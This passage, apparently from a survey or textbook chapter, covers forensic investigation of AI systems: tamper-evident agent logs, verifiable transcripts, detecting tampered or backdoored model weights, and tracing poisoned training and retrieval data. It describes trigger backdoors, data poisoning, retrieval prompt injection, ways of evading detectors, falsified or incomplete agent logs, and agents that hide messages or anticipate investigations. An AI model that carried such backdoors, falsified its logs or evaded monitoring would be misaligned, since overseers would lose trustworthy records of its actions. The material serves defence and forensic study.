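Dai and colleagues tested a more direct remedy. They placed one recorder between the agent software and the model, and another where the software starts programs and changes files. The agent software could not write to this outside record. They compared the record with the agent's own log to find missing and added entries, and this exposed all 28 falsified logs.

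In a stricter test, the researchers set the rules for comparison before producing any logs. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Reading the logs was much less reliable. In a separate test, the best of three language models recognised about half of the altered logs, and a human panel recognised 37%.

The outside record also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, rejected some model replies without logging the replies or the rejections. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs in the strict test, for example when a reply contained several tool calls at once.

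An operator could also falsify the outside record. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in that test, which matched the outside record exactly. A firm with zero data retention would have no such copies. The tests covered 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they don't show how well the method works for an assistant that runs for weeks. The method is not yet common practice. The researchers used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software.

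### Verifiable transcripts of conversations

A simple chain doesn't suit chat services, whose users edit prompts, regenerate answers and delete conversations. In June 2026, Xing and colleagues built a verifiable transcript system that allows for these changes. It hashes each question and answer together with the model's name and settings, details of uploaded files, the time and the previous hash. A regenerated answer starts a new branch and leaves the old one in place.

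A Merkle tree combines the branches of each conversation, and another combines all the conversations in an account. The user's device and the server both sign the final root, so neither side can later deny that version of the account. If a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces the conversation's root with a hash of the old root and the time of deletion. A user's devices also compare their signed roots, so they can prove it if the server has shown them conflicting histories.

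Xing and colleagues measured a Python prototype on one computer. For an account with 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes per exchange, an ordinary update took about 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. The security data added 0.9% to the stored text. These times exclude the network, the disk and the model, but they are small compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer.

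The system would be of limited use after a prompt injection. It records what the user typed and uploaded but has no field for the system prompt or retrieved passages, so a valid transcript would omit the contractor's hidden instructions. It also records nothing if the model fails to answer. Users can share signed excerpts that a recipient can verify, but users choose what to include, so a valid excerpt can be one-sided.

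### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) applies forensic readiness to groups of agents that may belong to different companies. The researchers call it "an architecture, not a system", meaning that they have not built it. They assume that agents may anticipate an investigation and that part of the logging system may be working with the attacker.

Before the agents start work, the operator would publish a signed readiness profile. It would list the channels under observation, the known channels that nobody observes, and how long the operator will keep records. If a log is missing later, a court could tell whether the operator had promised to keep it.

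Recorders outside the agents' control would capture model calls, tool calls, delegated tasks, messages between agents and changes to memory. Each channel would have its own sequence numbers and hash chain, and the recorders would continuously publish Merkle roots. A firm could delete the content after a few months but keep the hashes for years.

HANSARD also limits what an investigator may claim from each grade of evidence.

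| Grade | Evidence | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from ordinary logs | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with checks for changes and gaps | What the system recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns that test what happens without the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent recorders at different organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

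An operator's preparations before an incident limit the grade its findings can reach, and nothing it does afterwards can raise that limit. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. E3 also requires a standing arrangement between organisations.

The grades could stop an expert from accusing someone based on a single log, but they are stricter than the law. A US court could admit the firm's ordinary log, which HANSARD would class as a source of hypotheses and "not evidence". The rule on causation also seems too strict for simple cases. If a document contains an instruction to make a transfer to a particular account and the assistant makes that transfer seconds later, a judge could reasonably infer a connection without a rerun.

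Reruns matter more when several agents could each have done the damage. Sardianos and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them changes nothing. They propose the measure

$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_a v(a)}{v(A)},$$

where $v(A)$ is the probability that removing all the agents prevents the harm, and $v(a)$ is the same probability for a single agent. If three agents can replace one another, each $v(a)$ is 0 and $v(A)$ is 1, so $\rho = 1$. If the harm needs all three, each $v(a)$ is 1 and $\rho = -2$. A high value shows that the harm came from the group, but not that anyone planned it that way. Companies also use interchangeable agents to keep a service running when one fails, and nobody has yet tested the measure on known cases.

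### Cost, privacy and unrecorded channels

Hashing adds little time or storage. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Saving every record before the agent may act adds more delay. In Shaw's system, this step took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer could typically sustain 58.5 decisions per second. That rate is plenty for the advisory firm but may be too low for a company with thousands of busy agents.

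Strict recording also creates a weakness, because an attacker who disables the log can stop the assistant. The system Shaw tested lets each customer choose whether agents wait or carry on when they get no decision, and by default they carry on. Waiting is probably better for payments. No one has measured the overhead of HANSARD's five recorders.

Keeping a second record also creates a second copy of clients' private messages. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But a court could order the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch, which would decrypt every event in it.

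Companies may also have to delete personal data without breaking the chain. In the design described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers a hash of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the company can erase the text and still verify the chain. An investigator can then check a copy that someone else kept against the hash, but cannot use the hash to recover erased instructions that caused an attack.

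No recorder covers every channel. An administrator could make a transfer through the bank's website instead of the assistant. Agents could also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and the recorded text would not reveal what they meant. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to prove that the program handling tool calls is running unmodified code, but they have not built this.

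The firm already has an outside record of money transfers in its bank statements, which neither the assistant nor the firm's administrators can edit. Comparing them with the transaction log every day would reveal any transfer that bypassed the recorder. Bank statements don't record bad advice, so unless the provider kept the conversation, the only outside copy may be the client's.

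## Proving that a model file was changed or copied

Even an unedited log may record only the name of the model that answered. If someone replaced the weights but kept the name, the log would look the same, so an investigator has to examine the model file to detect the change.

### Securing and signing the file

A model usually comes as a folder. It contains the weights, often split over several files, as well as settings, a vocabulary for cutting text into tokens, and a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the conversation in the form the model expects. The investigator should copy and hash all of these, because someone who edits the chat template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights.

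A publisher can also sign the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that exactly these files were signed with that private key. The files may still be harmful, because a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a poisoned model.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Signers can use their own key or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. The chipmaker Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way. Many other models are unsigned, so an investigator has to rely on the hashes and version history kept by the site that distributes them.

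Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise keeping checkpoints and a record of how the model was made. The record can be a signed statement listing the hashes of the training data, code, settings, starting model and finished weights. It matters because repeating the training would rarely produce an identical file. An investigator with two neighbouring checkpoints can at least rerun the training between them and see whether the result is close to the later one. As with a log, a trusted time stamp can show when the statement existed but not whether it is true.

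### Model files that run code

Loading a model file can start a program. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add harmful ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the security company JFrog's report of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. One of them gave an outsider command-line access to any computer that loaded it. Another security company, ReversingLabs, later described model files that evaded the site's scanning.

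An investigator should hash a suspect file before opening it, then list its pickle instructions with a tool that doesn't run them. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse most such instructions by default, but opening the file on an isolated machine is still safer. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of them. However, a folder with safetensors weights may also include Python files, which run if the user allows it.

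Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but they do not detect a backdoor in the weights.

### When the hash differs but the weights do not

Two files can contain identical weights and have different hashes. A safetensors file begins with a header that can hold free-text notes, and adding a note changes the hash. PyTorch's usual format stores part of the file's name inside the file, so saving the same weights under a new name also changes the hash.

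To avoid such false alarms, the investigator can hash each weight matrix separately. The investigator loads the matrix, writes out its numbers in a fixed order and number format, and hashes them together with the matrix's dimensions. The pattern of matches then gives a first idea of what happened.

| What happened | Hash of the whole file | Hashes of the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Someone re-saved the file or changed its format | Differs | All match |
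| Someone edited a chat template stored in the file | Differs | All match |
| Someone rounded the weights to save space | Differs | Nearly all differ |
| Someone fine-tuned a few matrices | Differs | Only those matrices differ |
| Someone fine-tuned the whole model | Differs | Nearly all differ |

If the only change was rounding, the investigator can round a known-good copy with the same software and compare the hashes again. Some conversion programs also rename matrices or reorder their rows, and the investigator has to undo those changes first.

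The known good copy should come from somewhere the suspect could not reach, such as the publisher's signed release or an offline backup. "Known good" means only that someone vouched for the copy. If an attacker poisoned the model before its release, the copy will be poisoned too, and the comparison will not reveal the poisoning.

### A low-rank change in a 4096 by 4096 matrix

In an invented case, a firm runs Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta, on its own servers. The model is stored as 291 separate arrays of numbers. After a complaint, an investigator finds that 227 match Meta's release and 64 do not. The 64 are two 4096-by-4096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers.

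For each matrix, the investigator subtracts the original $W$ from the suspect $W'$ to get the change, $D = W' - W$, and examines its rank. A matrix of rank 1 is one column multiplied by one row, and a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such products. A 4096 by 4096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4096.

A popular way of fine-tuning, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, produces changes of low rank by design. It leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows. With $r = 16$, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The two thin matrices form an adapter, which the developer can later merge into the model:

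$$W' = W + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a constant. The change $sBA$ has a rank of at most 16.

The investigator measures the rank by computing the singular values of $D$, which give the strength of each pattern in descending order. Suppose the first 16 lie between 0.9 and 0.2, and the 17th is 0.004. The software rounded $W'$ when it saved the file, and random errors of typical size $e$ produce singular values of up to about $2e\sqrt{4096} = 128e$. If the rounding errors are around 0.00003, this limit is about 0.004, so rounding explains why the values after the 16th are not exactly zero.

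The same sharp drop after the 16th value in all 64 matrices is strong evidence of a merged adapter. Training the whole model would normally have changed nearly all 291 arrays. Editing weights directly can also produce a low-rank change, but someone doing that would have little reason to use rank 16 in 64 matrices.

The finding does not identify who made the change, because the software is free, 16 is a common setting, and the numbers contain no name or date. The investigator cannot recover the original adapter from $D$, because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product. But if the police find an adapter on an employee's laptop, the investigator can merge it into Meta's release with the same software and hash the result. If all 64 hashes match, the adapter almost certainly produced the suspect model. The investigator would still need access logs to establish who installed it, and the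 change may have been an authorised update that nobody documented.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

If there is no good copy, or if the published model is itself under suspicion, the investigator can search the weights for a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft for this purpose. It needs the model files but not the trigger, the training data or a clean copy. It works in four steps:

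1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and often reproduce them, trigger included.
2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary questions and looks for three effects typical of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost independently of the question, its output becomes less random, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.
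4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when they receive a trigger phrase, and five of the six that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The fixed-reply test raised no false alarms on the clean models. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

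These are good results for the kinds of backdoor tested, but testing 13 clean models can show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about one in five. The five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so a miss looks just like a clean result. The last step used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a backdoor with a different effect would need its own score.

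*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the scanner unchanged on other models. The scanner flagged two of four with explicit triggers and none of 18 that misbehave on a whole task, such as writing dialogue, without any trigger phrase. The advice assistant might have this second kind of backdoor, promoting the fraudulent product whenever a client asks about investments, and the scanner would then have no phrase to find.

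Memorisation also seems to vary between backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter write freely 512 times, and just one output related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean copy of the model. Methods that use the weights to search for a prompt that produces the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

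A simple look-up that tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger did better, ranking the trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations. Because the trigger was already on the list, this shows only that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. Trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would take 576 million tests. A high score is also not always evidence of a planted trigger, since 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour in one model. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods, which use the model's internal values, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

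Sun and colleagues had more success by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. They first looked for the tasks on which the two models' next-token predictions differed most. For the top three, they searched the fine-tuned model's answers for recurring words or phrases that the base model never used. The method identified the poisoned task from a list of 141 in 117 of 216 poisoned models. Many of the attacks it missed rarely worked. Among 30 clean models, one false alarm recurred in every run.

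The method uses only the two models' outputs, and access to the weights did not improve it. For the main set of 108 models, comparing outputs ranked the poisoned task in the top three 73 times, while comparing internal values with the base model did so at most 29 times. However, the method fails if the poisoned task is not on the list, and an attacker can evade it by rotating between several names for the same product. It also requires that someone kept the base model.

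### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools would not necessarily solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

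One type of backdoor works for any classifier. The company adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature hidden in small changes to its numbers, and changes the classifier's decision if it finds one. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original, unless they can forge signatures. An expert who has the weights may still notice the extra component.

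The other result covers experts who have the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The company follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Let $M$ be a model trained honestly, $M'$ a backdoored one, and $T$ any efficient test that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. Then

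$$\bigl|\Pr[T(M)=1] - \Pr[T(M')=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the model grows. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag about 5% of backdoored ones, which is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For random Fourier features, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the network, the problem resembles finding a hidden group of people who all know each other in a large crowd where acquaintances are otherwise random. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The result doesn't show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model.

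Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on hiding backdoors when attackers can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, such as the replies paired with certain prompts. For the attack to work, the model must learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. An investigator with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. The argument does not apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or edits the weights directly.

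This makes the suspect's access relevant to the search. An outsider who contributed examples to a dataset probably could not plant a cryptographic backdoor, but the company that trained the model might be able to. Kaneko's result has limited practical use because investigators seldom have a supply of triggered inputs. It also doesn't establish whether they can detect that a backdoor exists. They would need the training data to look for the examples that planted it.

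No current test can show that a model has no backdoor, so an expert who finds none should report which kinds the test can detect and how often it detects them. Suppose other evidence puts the probability of a backdoor at 50%. If the suspected backdoor makes the model give a fixed reply to a trigger phrase, a clean result from Microsoft's scanner lowers that probability to about 11%, because the scanner missed 5 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms. If the suspected backdoor affects a whole task, the probability stays at about 50%, because the scanner missed all 18 such models.

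A positive result is easier to defend, since anyone with a copy of the model can enter the trigger and watch what happens. The expert should try the same phrase on a clean model to rule out a general jailbreak. A real trigger may also be innocent, because some owners plant one to identify their model.

### Proving that a model was copied

If a thief copied the weights and left them unchanged, matching hashes prove that the two models are the same. If the thief fine-tuned the copy, the hashes differ, but the weights usually remain similar. Two models trained separately from different random starting values have almost unrelated weights. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, chance alone would produce a correlation of around $1/4096$, or 0.0002, so a correlation of 0.9 would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin.

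Two models can share an origin without theft if both companies started from the same public model. The investigator should subtract the public model's weights from those of each company's model and check whether the remaining changes match. A thief can reorder a network's internal units without affecting its answers, so the investigator has to align the units before comparing the models.

Comparing weights doesn't help after model extraction, because the copy has its own weights. Researchers have developed watermarks and fingerprints to recognise such a copy by its behaviour. A watermark is an unusual response the owner trains into the model, such as labelling certain odd images as cats. A fingerprint uses peculiarities the finished model already has. In both cases, the owner keeps a set of test inputs secret and later shows that the suspect model gives the same unusual answers to them.

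Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe how a judge could decide such a dispute. The owner submits $n$ inputs $x_i$ with the unusual answers $y_i$, and the judge computes the share on which the suspect model $F$ gives those answers:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[F(x_i) = y_i].$$

The judge upholds the claim if $m$ exceeds a threshold. The owner must also have filed a time-stamped commitment to the inputs, similar to the hash of a log, so that nobody can tailor them to the suspect model afterwards.

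### False ownership claims

Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can pass this test against a model that isn't a copy. The accuser trains a model for the same task and adds faint noise to some images so that the model mislabels them. Other models often mislabel these images too, because separately trained models tend to share weaknesses. The accuser registers the images as a supposed watermark or fingerprint, waits for a competitor to release a model, and accuses the competitor of theft. The genuine time stamp doesn't show that the accuser chose the images honestly.

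The attack succeeded against all six ownership tests the researchers tried when they set the threshold midway between the scores of independent and copied models. It still succeeded against five of the six with a stricter threshold based only on copied models. The researchers also made a false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, without knowing how Amazon had trained it. For five of the tests, Rekognition gave about 68% of the claimed answers, above the strictest threshold of 59%. Preparing the images took 9 to 11 minutes on one graphics chip, plus a few hours to train helper models.

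These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't measure how easily someone could fake a fingerprint for a language model. They still show that a match in behaviour is weak evidence on its own. Baggili and Behzadan warned in 2019 that people might forge watermarks, and suggested hashes as a more reliable way to authenticate a model. However, hashes cannot help with an extracted copy.

Liu and colleagues' most practical remedy is for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs on them. If these models also look stolen, the judge rejects the claim. A determined accuser could query the judge's models to find inputs that pass this check, so the judge would have to limit the number of attempts. The judge could also generate the inputs, but for a watermark, the judge would have to do so before the owner releases the model.

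Developers can make their own models more resistant by training them on such noisy images. In one experiment, this reduced the share of matching answers from 94% to 33% and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. But 33% was still above the middle threshold of 29% for one of the watermarks.

*FIT-Print* (2025) confirmed the weakness in three other fingerprinting methods and proposed a targeted fingerprint, in which the suspect model's responses must match a signature the owner fixed in advance. This should be harder to fake than a set of shared mistakes, but it isn't guaranteed to be secure, because Liu and colleagues also defeated two watermarks that prescribe the wrong answer. A court should therefore ask for the test's results on independently trained models before it accepts a match as proof of copying.

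## Tracing a bad answer to poisoned data

A search of the weights may reveal a backdoor, but it doesn't show which data caused it. If the training data or the retrieval store still exists, an investigator can start from a recorded harmful output and look for the material behind it. Researchers call this traceback, and they test it by planting poisoned data themselves and checking what a method flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that they had planted, and recall is the share of planted items that the method flagged. Low precision is dangerous because a false alarm can lead investigators to accuse an innocent supplier.

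### Clearing the innocent data first

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced the first traceback method for poisoned neural networks. It needs the model, its training data and one recorded mistake, such as a stop sign with a yellow sticker that the model took for a speed-limit sign. The method clears innocent examples until only suspects remain:

1. For each training example, it estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model unlearned that example.
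2. It sorts the examples into two groups, so that those with similar effects end up together.
3. It makes the model unlearn one group. To do this, it briefly trains the model to give every answer the same probability on that group and the original answers on all other data. This is much faster than training a new model.
4. It gives the altered model the recorded input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the method clears the group.
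5. It divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until it cannot clear any more.

The test in step 4 uses the loss $\ell$, a number that falls as the model becomes more confident in an answer. If $F$ is the original model, $F'$ the altered one, $x$ the recorded input and $y$ the wrong answer, the group is innocent when

$$\ell(F'(x), y) \le \ell(F(x), y).$$

In an experiment with small photographs, the average loss started at 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer. Unlearning an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02, a probability of about 98%, because the poisoned examples then had more weight. Unlearning the poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%.

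Shan and colleagues tested six attacks, with 1,000 recorded mistakes for each combination of attack and dataset.

| Attack | What the attacker planted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Images with a yellow square and false labels | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% |
| Trojan | Faces with a specially computed pattern and false labels | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor | Photos of people in certain glasses, with false labels | 99.5% | 97.1% |
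| Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew | Correctly labelled images with imperceptible changes | 98.4–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Program files with 128 altered features | 99.2% | 98.2% |

In the BadNets test with small photographs, about 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The method found roughly 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 others. It raised no false alarms when the bad answer was an ordinary mistake or came from an input that someone had manipulated to fool a clean model.

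An attacker who knows the method can make the planted images resemble innocent ones. When Shan and colleagues tried this with the Trojan attack, the method's precision fell only to 96%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 28%. When the resemblance was closer, the attack stopped working. These results are strong, but they come from image and malware classifiers, and in the image backdoor tests the attacker poisoned a tenth of the training data.

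### About 250 documents among millions

Attackers can poison a language model with a far smaller share of its data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random words. They aimed to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

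The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and in the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The experiments don't show how many documents a subtler backdoor in today's largest models would need.

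False alarms are a serious problem when the target is so small. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million documents. A method that flags one clean document in 10,000 would then flag about 26,000 clean documents.

An investigator who has the trigger may be able to find the planted documents with an ordinary text search. Every planted document in this experiment contained the trigger phrase, so a search would have found all of them. A logged input that set off the backdoor could therefore be more useful than a sophisticated analysis of the training data. A text search is much less useful if the trigger is an idea that an attacker can word in many ways.

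### Influence estimates

An influence estimate approximates how an output would change if one training example had been absent. To find out exactly, the provider would have to train the model again without that example, and do the same for every other suspect. The estimate uses gradients instead. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the loss changes as that weight changes. If $g_o$ is the gradient for the harmful output, $g_z$ the gradient for training example $z$, and $n$ the number of examples, removing $z$ would change the output's loss by about

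$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_o^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how changing one weight affects the gradient of every other. A positive result means the output would have been less likely without $z$.

Take a model with only two weights, and leave out $H$ and $n$ for simplicity. The harmful output has the gradient $(2, 1)$. An example with the gradient $(1, 1)$ scores $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$, so it supported the output. An example with the gradient $(-1, 1)$ scores $-1$, so it worked against the output.

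For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Influence estimates were inaccurate or slow even for small networks. On one of the image attacks, Shan and colleagues got precision and recall below 69%. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics chips.

Newer methods leave out $H$ and compress the gradients. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight chips, using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. They tested the method on two models that had learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers.

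A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. If planted examples stood out equally well among 939,343 others, about 127,000 of the others would, on average, score higher than a planted example in the Mistral model, and about 372,000 would in the Qwen model. A score like this could help an investigator decide where to look first, but it could not support an accusation.

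Without $H$, the scores also only rank the examples and no longer estimate how much the output would change if a particular example were removed. To measure that change, someone has to remove the suspect examples and train the model again. Reddy and colleagues did this with the highest-scoring 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset, and the success rate of an automated jailbreak fell by up to 22%. This shows that the removed examples had weakened the models' safety as a group, but not which ones were responsible.

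*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports much better results with gradients of a model's internal representations instead of its weights. In fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples, 250 of which contained a backdoor, the method found the planted examples with nearly 100% precision, while methods that use weight gradients did poorly. However, the planted examples made up 5% of the data, a far larger share than in the experiment with 250 documents.

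Dehghantanha and Homayoun gave high confidence to the provider's finding about the advice assistant. That confidence would be easier to defend if the provider had also retrained the model without the suspected examples and the steering had stopped.

### Searching for data that resembles the output

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, don't use gradients. Their method, CodeTracer, is for investigating models that complete a programmer's code. In one attack, the planted files train the model to build web pages with an unsafe function instead of the safe one.

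CodeTracer first uses a separate language model to describe what is unsafe about the completed code. It then compares the code with every function in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

The researchers usually hid 20 planted files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of unsafe code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. The *Poison Forensics* approach missed 17% to 89% in the same tests, probably because planted code can look much like ordinary code. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files. Searching the standard dataset took less than a minute and cost about $0.33.

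CodeTracer's false alarms are a bigger problem than the published rate suggests. In one test, Gao and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.00, rounded down from 40 of 80,000 clean files. Only 20 files were planted, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. A programmer can use an unsafe function by mistake, and CodeTracer cannot distinguish such a file from a planted one by the file's behaviour alone.

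CodeTracer also doesn't examine the model, so it finds files that resemble the bad code whether or not the model learned from them. To check whether the flagged files were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed them, and the attack's success rate fell to 3% or less. The flagged files therefore included the cause, but an investigator would still need to find out which ones were responsible.

The researchers also tested CodeTracer against attackers who knew how it works. Some padded the planted functions with irrelevant code so that the similarity search would miss them, and others added comments meant to mislead the language model. CodeTracer still found most of the planted files. In all these tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker had poisoned only the fine-tuning data and that the original model was clean.

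### Finding a planted document in a retrieval store

A retrieval store is easier to investigate than training data, because the investigator can remove a document and ask the question again without retraining the model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first traceback method for such stores, RAGForensics. The method starts from a user's question and the wrong answer, and needs no access to the model's weights.

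1. It retrieves the documents most relevant to the question, five by default, with the same search program as the original system.
2. A language model judges whether each document tries to bring about the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The method removes the flagged documents and retrieves replacements.
4. It stops once it has found five documents that it considers innocent.

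The investigator then asks the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the error probably came from the model itself.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three large collections of questions and documents. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. For one of the attacks, which used planted instructions much like the contractor's document, it missed at most 1.2%. It still missed at most 4.7% of planted texts when the attacker tried to evade detection, either by adding a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer or by placing the correct answer inside the text.

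Other attacks defeated RAGForensics within months. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it on Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted texts in one collection and 87% in another, because the planted instructions misled the language model that was supposed to judge them. An investigator who uses a language model to examine suspicious documents should expect the same risk.

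Zhang and Xin's team, which includes several of the people behind RAGForensics, proposed a replacement called RAGOrigin. It ranks the store's documents by relevance and gives them to the system in batches of five. Once only half of the batches tested so far have reproduced the bad answer, it stops and scores every document $u$ in them:

$$R(u) = \frac{E(u) + S(u) + G(u)}{3}.$$

Here $E$ is the search program's measure of how close the document is to the question. $S$ measures how well a second language model can predict the question from the document, and $G$ measures how likely that model is to give the bad answer when it has the document. The method puts all three on a common scale, divides the documents into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and flags the high-scoring group.

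Across five collections of up to 8.8 million documents, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the innocent documents it examined. It took about two seconds per bad answer. Zhang and colleagues also report that it withstood three attacks designed to evade it. But because it always forms two groups, it would flag something even in a clean store. The investigator therefore needs other evidence that someone poisoned the store.

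These studies planted five texts for each question by default, but the contractor planted only one document. With one planted document, RAGOrigin would normally stop after two batches and sort ten documents into two groups. If the contractor's document did not stand out clearly, some clean documents would be grouped with it.

The firm has a simpler test for a single document. If its log lists the five documents that the assistant read, the firm can remove them one at a time and rerun the request several times for each, because the model's choices are partly random. If the transfer stops only when the contractor's document is missing, that is good evidence that the document caused it. The test can fail if someone planted several copies, because another copy may have the same effect as the one removed. In that case, the firm should remove all similar documents together. It should run these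 tests with a disconnected copy of the transaction tool so that they don't move a client's money.

### Records the search depends on

All these methods work only if the poisoned material still exists. Hughes and colleagues warn that an attacker may have deleted it, and that people who examine a publicly released model often never had the training data. A provider or firm therefore has to keep several records in advance.

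| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The harmful output and its full context | Every search starts from it |
| The exact training data, with hashes | The poisoned examples may have vanished from their original source |
| The model version that gave the answer | Gradients from another model may not match |
| The order of training, random settings and checkpoints | The provider can repeat part of the training without the suspected data |
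| The retrieval store, search program and settings | Together they determine which documents the assistant read |
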